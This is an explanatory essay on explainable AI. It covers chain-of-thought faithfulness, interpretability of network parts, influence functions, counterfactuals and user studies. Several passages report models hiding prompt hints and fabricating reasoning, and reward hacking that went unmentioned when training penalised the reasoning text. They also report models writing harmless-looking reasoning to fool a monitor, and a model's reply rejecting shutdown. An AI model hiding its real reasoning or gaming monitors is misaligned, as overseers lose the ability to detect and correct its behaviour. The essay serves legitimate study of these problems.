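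Researchers usually test chains of thought by planting something in the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In a well-known early example from 2023, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models never mentioned the pattern in their chains of thought.

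In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. They put an answer into the prompt as a hint and checked whether the models acknowledged it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. In a similar test by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Training in reasoning seems to help, but the rate for the same model depends a lot on the test. All of these models are well over a year old.

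Researchers can sometimes see that a model has made up the reasoning it gives. Barez and colleagues retell a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. An answer of 4 required a certain cosine to be 0.8, since 4/5 = 0.8. The model wrote this value down as if it had calculated it, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

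Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts with no planted bias. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. Preliminary evidence suggests that these models were biased towards "yes" or "no" and produced arguments to match. The rate of unfaithful reasoning was as high as 13% for some commercial models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

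The same Claude model failed to acknowledge about 75% of the hints, but contradicted itself in this way in only one case in 2,500. The two figures measure different things. The hint tests measure how often a model reports an influence that is known to be present, not how often hidden influences occur in ordinary use. The test by Arcuschin and colleagues uses ordinary questions, but detects only the influences that lead to a contradiction. A model that always favoured the more famous of two rivers could invent its arguments without ever contradicting itself.

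Careful readers can spot some flaws in a model's written reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out the longest side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13". The model had corrected the mistake, but the correction does not appear in the text.

### How many researchers rely on it

Barez and colleagues also measured how often researchers treat chains of thought as explanations. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned the technique, and had GPT-4o classify each one based on excerpts. In 21.7% of the papers, the central claims depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's internal computation. Most of these used the chain of thought in their method, for example to diagnose the model's errors, and 3.1% of all the papers relied on it for safety. Another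 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but didn't use it for anything else.

The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), though these are small numbers. It did not fall during the year the papers cover. Chen and colleagues published their study only a few weeks before that year ended, so the survey can't show whether researchers have become more careful because of it.

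### Incomplete or unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that critics have read too much into the hint tests. A network does many things at once, and any account of it in words has to leave most of them out. In their view, a model that fails to mention a hint may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one.

They first reproduced the usual result. For example, they told three small models that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C, an option the model would not have picked without the hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. With subtler hints, such as black squares marking an answer, almost none mentioned the hint.

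They then tested these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought in other ways. When they replaced the whole text with three dots, the model's answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In another test, they trained the model to unlearn a single reasoning step. For one of the models, at least half of the chains of thought they could test had a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

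These tests are fairly lenient. A chain of thought passes the unlearning test if even one of its steps matters. Barez and colleagues point out that when a test deletes or rewrites reasoning, the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may respond unpredictably for that reason alone. Replacing the reasoning with three dots could easily have this effect.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. If n attempts at a question end in the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

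1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for two Llama models. For the other kinds of hint it hardly rose at all. They conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because models do mention the professor if they get more chances.

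This seems to be Zaman and Srivastava's weakest argument. The chance of at least one mention never falls as the number of attempts grows. A model that mentions the hint at random in 13% of its attempts will mention it at least once in 16 attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads a single chain of thought, as most people do, would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the result is unlikely to be luck, because it differs so much between hints. But a model that never mentions black squares would also produce a flat line. They also used a language model to detect the mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, but the sampling result depends directly on the language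 model's detections.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. The two effects are

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, old reasoning) − p(old prompt, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(old prompt, new reasoning) − p(old prompt, old reasoning)

where the new reasoning is what the model writes after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 0.1 to begin with. If adding the hint and keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If removing the hint and inserting the new reasoning raises it to 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.3. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect. So the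 chain of thought wasn't just decoration added to a decision the model had already made. They found similar effects in two larger models, though not in every setting, and in one of these the reasoning sometimes worked against the hinted answer.

That at least partly meets two of the four conditions, causal relevance and causal dependence, but it does not help with completeness. Suppose a language model is biased against foreign-born applicants. An applicant's place of birth leads it to write three sentences about how worrying her debt is, and those sentences lead it to refuse her application. The written reasoning did produce the refusal, but an auditor who reads it will find no trace of the bias.

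The dispute is therefore partly about what "faithful" means, because Barez and colleagues include completeness and Zaman and Srivastava mostly don't. Both sides accept that a chain of thought may leave things out. But the hint tests count only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a model that leaves out the hint is omitting a critical cause rather than one of the many small influences that any summary has to omit. That is a serious failure for someone who wants to find hidden influences, whether or not it is called unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that this doesn't show everything else in the text is false.

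### What chains of thought are good for

Barez and colleagues still accept that reading chains of thought can be a useful way to monitor a model, because the chain of thought only has to contain some sign of what the model is doing, not everything that affected its answer. They cite a study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in which the chains of thought of models in training showed that the models were cheating on their tasks.

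A chain of thought is probably most informative when the task is hard. The loan decision is so simple that a model could make it without writing anything, so what it writes may have no effect on its answer. A model that has to plan twenty steps ahead may be unable to do so without writing some of the plan down. Several researchers have therefore argued that harmful behaviour that requires real planning will tend to be visible in the chain of thought. Barez and colleagues reply that models may use the chain of thought to reason in some situations but not in others. Some models also do better when allowed to print meaningless filler before they answer, so part of the benefit of a chain of thought may come from the extra computation rather than the words.

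Verbal explanations are likely to have gaps because a network often has several routes to the same answer. A model asked for the square root of 144 might remember the fact, recognise a similar problem and calculate the answer all at once, but the text can describe only one of these routes. When Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought, the model still answered 12. Much of the evidence for these parallel routes comes from small models, though, and Barez and colleagues admit that it may not carry over perfectly to larger ones.

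People's stated reasons may often be unfaithful too, but Barez and colleagues answer that in important matters we can check what people say against documents and other evidence, while few users check a model's chain of thought this way. Developers can also train a model, even by accident, so that what it writes doesn't match what it does.

### Penalising the written reasoning

Such an accident happened at Google, and it supports Lipton's warning that explanations optimised to please people can mislead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

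Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who judged by the reasoning alone would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

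If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of undisclosed shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46, while the number of disclosed ones would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. So the model seems to have kept disclosing most of its shortcuts, but in far fewer words.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as much at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though it is only one comparison. Baker and colleagues had already produced a similar result deliberately. When they rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking text and kept misbehaving.

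Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The accident also means that how much people can learn from a chain of thought depends on how the developers trained the model. A bank that buys a language model usually won't know whether training ever penalised the model's reasoning, and it can't find out by reading the chain of thought.

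### Describing the parts of a network

Descriptions of a network's internal parts are easier to check, because there is something to compare them with. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text along with how strongly a neuron responded to each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
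2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activity. The closer the match, the higher the description's score.

Krening's explainer scored well for sounding like a person, whereas here a description scores well only if it helps predict what the network does. A plausible but wrong description should therefore score badly.

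Whether it does badly depends on the test cases. Suppose that a network for loan decisions has a neuron that is active (1) for applicants with both a missed payment and high debt, and inactive (0) for everyone else. Someone describes it as a neuron for missed payments:

| Missed payment | High debt | Real activity | Activity predicted from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
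| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.58. If the test uses only applicants with both problems or neither, the correlation is 1, and the test won't reveal that the description is wrong. Tigges and colleagues' comparison with random text has a similar weakness.

Lindsey and colleagues' study of addition shows how hard it can be to describe a unit correctly. They first found the unit for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 in sums like 36 + 59, but it also activated on astronomical tables and academic citations. One citation was of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year next. The journal's volume numbers start from 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Someone who had seen only the citations might have described the unit as one for years that end in 5, and that description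 would have fit every citation they had seen.

They also tested what the unit does by replacing it with the unit for adding two numbers that end in 9, and the model then predicted 1998 instead of 1995. The three-step cycle doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because it only tests whether a description predicts when a neuron is active. But Lindsey and colleagues describe their brief labels as very rough interpretations that miss a lot of detail.

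Other methods translate a model's internal activity directly into text, instead of describing one neuron at a time. Barez and colleagues call this activation verbalisation, and class it among the methods that are efficient but give only coarse or correlational results. The system that produces the text is also trained, so its descriptions depend on what its developers trained it to match. If it learned from people's guesses about what a network was doing, it could repeat those guesses in fluent sentences. Researchers would then have to change the activity it describes and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the description implies.

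### Explanation as a conversation

A language model can respond to what a particular person doesn't understand, whereas a refusal letter gives every applicant the same kind of answer. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using this ability in a conversation of several turns. The model would work out what the user already knows and offer help without waiting for the right question, so that the user comes to understand the model better. They compare the model to a teacher, who succeeds only if the student learns something.

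The refused applicant could ask whether the new account mattered, then what would happen if she paid off her debt, and then why her neighbour got a loan despite a missed payment. With the earlier methods, each question needed a different calculation, and she would have had to know which one to ask for. A good conversational system might detect that she believes debt and missed payments count separately, and tell her that the combination adds 0.4.

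Kim and colleagues are more interested in what models have learned that people don't know. For example, they imagine a version of the chess program AlphaZero that talks with the player, finds out which ideas are just beyond the player's current understanding and sets puzzles about them. They also describe work in which researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary, such as one for what the model treats as a good answer, which may not be quite what people mean by "good". People can then use the word to discuss the concept with the model.

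All this depends on the model cooperating. Kim and colleagues say that conversation may not suit a model that deceives people, and that inspecting the network directly may work better when the stakes are high. They suggest combining the two. Researchers could switch off or amplify parts of a network while asking the model what it is doing, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers can see. This might expose some lies, but the model that explained addition had no need to lie, and its account still didn't match what researchers saw.

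Even with a cooperative model, it is hard to tell whether such conversations work. What the user says is part of the method, so researchers can't run it on a fixed set of test cases as they would run LIME. Two people with the same question will have different conversations. If the model teaches something no human knows, its claims are also hard to check. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing human users with language models where appropriate, and measuring whether people get better at a task such as finding faults in a model. However, language models may be poor stand-ins for confused applicants, and a false explanation can also improve people's performance, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system.

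Adapting to the user also carries a risk. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's picture of the user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways. An applicant who suspects that her new account was to blame may ask about it first, and a model that tends to agree with users may confirm her suspicion. Another applicant with the same finances who asks about her debt may get a different reason.

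Kim and colleagues recommend that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation, like the minutes of a meeting, so that other people can examine it. If the summary lists the new account as the reason for the score, the bank can run the loan model again with an old account and see that the score is still 0.8.

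## Explaining by example

The bank could also answer the refused applicant by pointing to other applicants. People often explain decisions this way. Lawyers cite precedents, and radiologists compare a suspected tumour with typical ones. But an example can mean several things, and each makes a different claim about the model:

| Kind of example | What the bank would show her | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
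| Similar case | A past applicant whom the model represents in much the same way | The model treats the two of them alike |
| Prototype | A typical refused applicant | She resembles the cases that stand for refusals |
| Influential training case | A past borrower from the training data | Without this borrower, her score would have been different |
| Counterfactual | An imaginary applicant who differs from her in one respect | With this difference, the model would have approved her |

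Similar cases and prototypes depend on resemblance, so somebody has to choose how to measure it. Influential cases and counterfactuals are about what would have happened if something had been different, so in principle people can check them by making the change.

### Similar cases

Suppose the bank finds two past applicants. One had a missed payment, low debt and a new account, and the other had a missed payment, high debt and an old account. Each differs from the refused applicant in one feature, so by that count they are equally similar to her. But the model scored the first 0.3 and approved the loan, and scored the second 0.8 and refused it.

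Lipton describes a 1999 suggestion by Caruana and others to measure similarity inside the model instead. After training a neural network, developers run the past cases and the new case through it and record the activations of a hidden layer, a layer between the input and the output. They then report the past cases whose activations are closest to the new case's. Researchers use the same technique to study how models represent words, by listing each word's nearest neighbours.

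Suppose the loan model were a small network with three hidden units, whose values are 0.2A, 0.1B and 0.4AB. These are the distances from the refused applicant:

| Past applicant | Features that differ | Distance in the hidden layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt, old account | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Missed payment, low debt, new account | 1 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| No missed payment, high debt, new account | 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

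The applicant with the old account is now a perfect match, because none of the hidden units depends on the account. The choice of layer still matters. An early layer might carry information about the account that later layers discard, so the best match there could depend on a fact that doesn't affect the decision. If the developers compared only the final scores, anyone with a score of 0.8 would be a perfect match, whatever the reasons for the score.

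A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k most similar past cases and predicts their majority class, so listing those cases fully explains its prediction. An ordinary neural network doesn't look up past cases, so the nearest neighbours show only that it represents them and the new case similarly.

### In what respect the cases are alike

The main objection to examples is that people can't tell from them how two cases are similar. Real loan applications have dozens of features, and two refused applicants might share a postcode and an employer as well as their debts. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, report that supplying only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and that users may not see why the case is relevant. They recommend choosing cases by how useful they are for an explanation.

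The most useful case may not be the nearest. If the applicant owes 10,000, she could dismiss the refusal of someone who owed 10,100, since that person owed more. The refusal of an otherwise identical person who owed 8,000 would be more convincing, even though that debt is further from hers.

One reply to the objection is to add a contrasting case. If the bank shows her both of the past applicants it found, she can see that the one who differed from her only in having an old account was also refused, while the one who differed only in having low debt got the loan. She needs both cases to learn that her debt mattered and the age of her account didn't. But this works only because each past applicant matches her on every other feature. With dozens of features, the bank probably couldn't find such people, and she would again have to guess which features mattered.

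Contrasting cases also help with prototypes, which can make a class look narrower than it is. Suppose the bank approved 100 applicants, of whom 25 had only a missed payment, 15 had only high debt and 60 had neither problem. The natural prototype is someone with neither problem, but anyone who saw only that case might think the bank approves only such people. MMD-critic, a method from 2016, therefore also picks out cases that the prototypes represent badly. Here it might add an approved applicant who had missed a payment.

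Another reply is to mark the parts that two cases share.

### Networks that compare parts of images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built this into an image classifier called ProtoPNet. (Rudin was one of the researchers.) It identifies 200 species of bird, with ten stored prototypes for each, in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell.
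2. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between each prototype and each cell, and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant.
3. It keeps the highest score for each prototype.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a stored head of that species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, the squared distances were about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With those weights, the two heads would add 3.23 to the clay-coloured sparrow's total and subtract 0.53 from the Brewer's sparrow's total.

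During training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest part of a real training image of the same species. They can then show people the matching region of the new photograph next to the training image. An earlier network had generated pictures of its prototypes, but these didn't look realistic when the training data were natural photographs. People probably learn more from real photographs anyway, since Borowski and colleagues found them more informative than feature visualisations.

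Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. Its explanations are more closely tied to the output than a list of nearest neighbours, because the network predicts the species from the similarity scores. But the explanations make sense to people only if the parts the network scores as similar also look similar to a person.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this kind of matching can fail in both directions. They first changed some pixels in test photographs by amounts too small for people to notice. In one case, a network that had matched a stored example of a bird's head to the head in the photograph now matched it to the stomach instead, with an even higher score. The network still named the species correctly.

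For the second test, the researchers trained networks on data in which the images of 100 of the 200 species were heavily compressed JPEGs. Compressed test photographs of those species matched the prototypes well. When the researchers used the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. So the networks were partly recognising the compression, and the highlighted regions did not show this.

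The first result required deliberately designed noise, so it may matter little in ordinary use. The second is more worrying, because different hospitals use different scanners. A network could match two scans by the scanner's noise while showing the doctor two tumours that look alike. Highlighting therefore answers only part of the objection, because it shows people where the similarity is but they still have to guess what it consists of. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat, and they don't reject prototypes.

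### Influential training cases

A training case can resemble the new one without having had much effect on the model. To find the cases that did, developers could remove each case in turn, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but this would take far too long with a large dataset. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the effect using a technique from statistics. If the developers removed the training case z, the model's output f for a new case x would change by about

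(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients (∇) here are rates of change with respect to the model's parameters, not its features:

- n is the number of training cases.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss (the model's error) on z. It measures how hard z pulls on the parameters, and it is zero if the model already fits z perfectly.
- H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place, and multiplying by its inverse turns the pull into a movement.
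- ∇f(x) measures how much the output for x changes as the parameters move. The ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

Koh and Liang mostly calculate the effect on the loss for x instead of the output, but the formula has the same form.

Suppose the bank trained the loan model by minimising squared error on past loans, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. Ten borrowers had both a missed payment and high debt, and eight of them defaulted, so the model gives such people a score of 0.8. The formula then reduces to (0.8 − y)/10 for each of the ten, where y is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise:

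| Borrowers removed | Estimated score for the applicant | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One who repaid | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One who defaulted | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Seven who defaulted | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The two borrowers who repaid have the most influence, although they lowered her score. Each defaulter has only a quarter as much influence, and the model would still refuse her if any one of them were removed. No single past borrower is therefore responsible for the refusal.

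The last row shows a limit of the method. The summed estimates for seven defaulters predict another refusal, but the retrained model would approve her. Koh and Liang acknowledge that influence functions measure the effects of small changes, and they leave open the effects of larger changes, such as removing a whole group of patients.

Influential cases can look nothing like the new case. When Koh and Liang trained a network to tell dogs from fish, one of the most helpful training images for recognising a particular fish was a picture of a dog. They also found that some training images of a handwritten 7 made a model less confident that another 7 was a 7.

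In another test, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made many mistakes about children. The cause wasn't clear from its coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated how much each training patient influenced a wrong prediction about a child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The model was linear, so this also supports Lipton's view that readable parameters aren't always the most useful explanation.

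### Fragile estimates

Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic regression, and for a network with about 2,600 parameters the correlation was 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found much worse results for deeper networks. For the handwritten digit on which each network made its largest error, they compared the estimated and actual rankings of the 40 most influential training images. The rank correlation was 0.87 for Koh and Liang's small network, 0.51 for a somewhat larger one and 0.22 for ResNet-50, which is far deeper. The results also varied a lot with the training settings and the test image.

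For two ImageNet test images, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining wasn't a reliable standard there either. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for longer on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679, a change that could easily exceed the effect of removing a single training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that much of the apparent error comes from comparing the estimates with a network retrained from scratch without the case. Such a network may end up with quite different parameters for reasons unrelated to the missing case. Influence functions instead estimate how the trained network would adjust to losing the case if its parameters and its other predictions had to stay close to what they are now. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions usually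 estimated this adjustment accurately.

Influence estimates are good enough for some purposes. When Koh and Liang deliberately mislabeled a tenth of the emails in a spam dataset, checking the most influential emails first found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss. But the estimates aren't a full answer for a loan applicant who wants to know whether the bank would have refused her if it had never lent to a particular borrower. That depends on how the model would turn out if it were retrained without that borrower, which is what the estimates predict least reliably for deep networks.

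### Tracing a language model's output to its training text

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation of the Hessian called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was 300 million. In one example, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little else to do with it. For the largest model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

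Grosse and colleagues concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that such replies seem to come from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. Influence was spread over many passages, so a few striking ones can't explain the reply. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training text. They also calculated influences for the model before fine-tuning, although the assistant that gave the reply had been fine-tuned.

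Computing requirements have since become less of an obstacle. The software in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs several attribution methods on models with 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors. Accuracy is less settled, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still call the task a fundamental open problem. They briefly train the model to make its own output more or less likely, then check which training passages it predicts better or worse. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 2% of the explainability papers they examined were about data attribution.

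Yu, Wang and colleagues ran the clearest recent test in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They taught a model invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents it could have learned each fact from. They checked how many of these documents each method ranked at the top. When one document stated each fact, TRAK found about 90% of them, but with 50 documents per fact it found less than 10%. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added documents that imitated the wording of the questions but were about other functions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. A plain keyword search did well throughout, though the unique names of the made-up functions gave it an advantage.

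When 50 documents state the same fact, a method may be right to give each one low influence, because removing any one of them may change nothing, as with the eight defaulters. But documents about other functions should matter even less, so a method that ranks them higher has failed.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. If p is the probability the model gives to the right word, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is

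∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

Once the model has learned a fact well enough that p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient at that word a hundredfold. Averaging over the whole document then weakens the remaining signal further. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Dropping the factor also improved one method's results 4.9-fold on another benchmark, which checks rankings by retraining. These improvements are large, but the main tests used short invented facts and a model with four billion parameters.

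Developers train commercial models in several stages with different data and aims, which further complicates attribution. *DebugLM* (2026) describes attribution in such cases as fundamentally unstable and proposes training models to track where their knowledge came from. Steerling-8B also offers a link to its training data, but Madsen and colleagues describe this as retrieving similar data. Similarity alone does not show whether the model would have written something else without that data.

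Developers may also hope to use attribution to choose better training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should help with such decisions, but that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. On this view, attribution adds an explanation of why some data work better.

### Counterfactual explanations

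A counterfactual explanation changes the input instead of the training data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with European data protection law in mind. The explanation is that the model gave a certain score because some variables had certain values, and would have given a different score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. If x is an applicant's data, one looks for the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) among inputs that lead to a different decision.

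For the refused applicant, there are three ways to change one feature:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.2 | Approved |
| Low debt | 0.3 | Approved |
| Older account | 0.8 | Refused |

The two counterfactuals are therefore equally small, but the one about her debt is much more useful to her, because she may be able to pay off the debt and can't undo a missed payment. So Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what they can change. They don't recommend a single measure of distance, and note that philosophers have long disagreed about how to measure the distance between possible worlds. Distance is even harder to measure when features have different units. If the model would approve her after she repaid 2,000 or after she waited six months, nobody can say which change is smaller without deciding how many months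 of waiting equal 1,000 of repayment.

A counterfactual states how the imaginary case differs from the real one, so it avoids the main objection to examples. People can use it without understanding the model, and a bank can check it by running the model once. But it describes only the current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time an applicant tries again.

Developers can use a neural network's gradients to search for small changes efficiently, though finding the smallest one is hard in Barceló and colleagues' sense. For images, the smallest change is often noise too faint for people to see, like the noise in the earlier bird example, and it doesn't explain why the network gave its answer. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered input has to be realistic as well as close to the original, and they thought counterfactuals for images would need more research. Counterfactuals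 for loan applications should be realistic too. If an applicant could raise her income only by changing jobs, the counterfactual should change both her income and her job.

A single counterfactual also leaves out most of what the model depends on. If a bank tells a rejected applicant only that it would have approved her loan had her debt been lower, she may think that her missed payment was harmless. The omission matters more when the missing feature is her race. A counterfactual that changes only someone's race shows that the decision depended on it, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A bank whose model penalised foreign-born applicants could truthfully tell each of them that it would have approved the loan if their debt had been lower.

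## Experiments that compare the forms on people

Different ways of measuring explanations often favour different forms. Suppose the bank has to choose between a sentence, a chart and a past case as its standard explanation for loan decisions. It could ask people which form they prefer, or how much each form makes them trust the model. It could run a simulation test, in which people see explanations and then predict the model's outputs. It could also check whether employees make better lending decisions with the explanation than without it.

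Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Real people do the real task. Loan officers, for example, would use the explanations on loan applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest also testing how well explanations written by people help with the same task.
- Real people do a simplified task. Laypeople might pick the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
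- No people take part. Researchers score explanations by a formal stand-in, such as the number of features they mention. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one.

### The average effect on decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people classified cases. The effect size, g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. People who got an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people who got no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who got the advice alone (g = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, these effects are about 4 points and 0.7 points.

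Even the pooled effect of 0.09 may be too high. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, but in those with a low risk it was only 0.05 and not statistically significant. Without the high-risk experiments, the pooled effect is 0.07 and the interval includes zero. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

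Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). People gained more from AI in the experiments where it provided explanations. But those experiments may have differed from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat such links as hypotheses to test. Haag's figure is better evidence on the effect of explanations because it comes from comparing people who did the same task with and without them.

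Reviews of medical studies differ on how often explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists 13 studies of performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But most of those 34 studies seem to have compared doctors before and after they got help, and at least some of the gains came from advice and explanations together, so the advice alone could have produced them.

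### Heatmaps and nearest neighbours

An average effect close to zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. They saw each photograph with the network's proposed label and its confidence in that label. Some also saw a heatmap of the important pixels. Others saw nearest neighbours, here the three training images of the proposed class that the network represented most similarly to the photograph. One version of the task used ImageNet's thousand categories, many of them everyday objects, and the other used 120 breeds of dog.

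| What people saw | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Also a Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Also an Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Also a heatmap of the main object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Also three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

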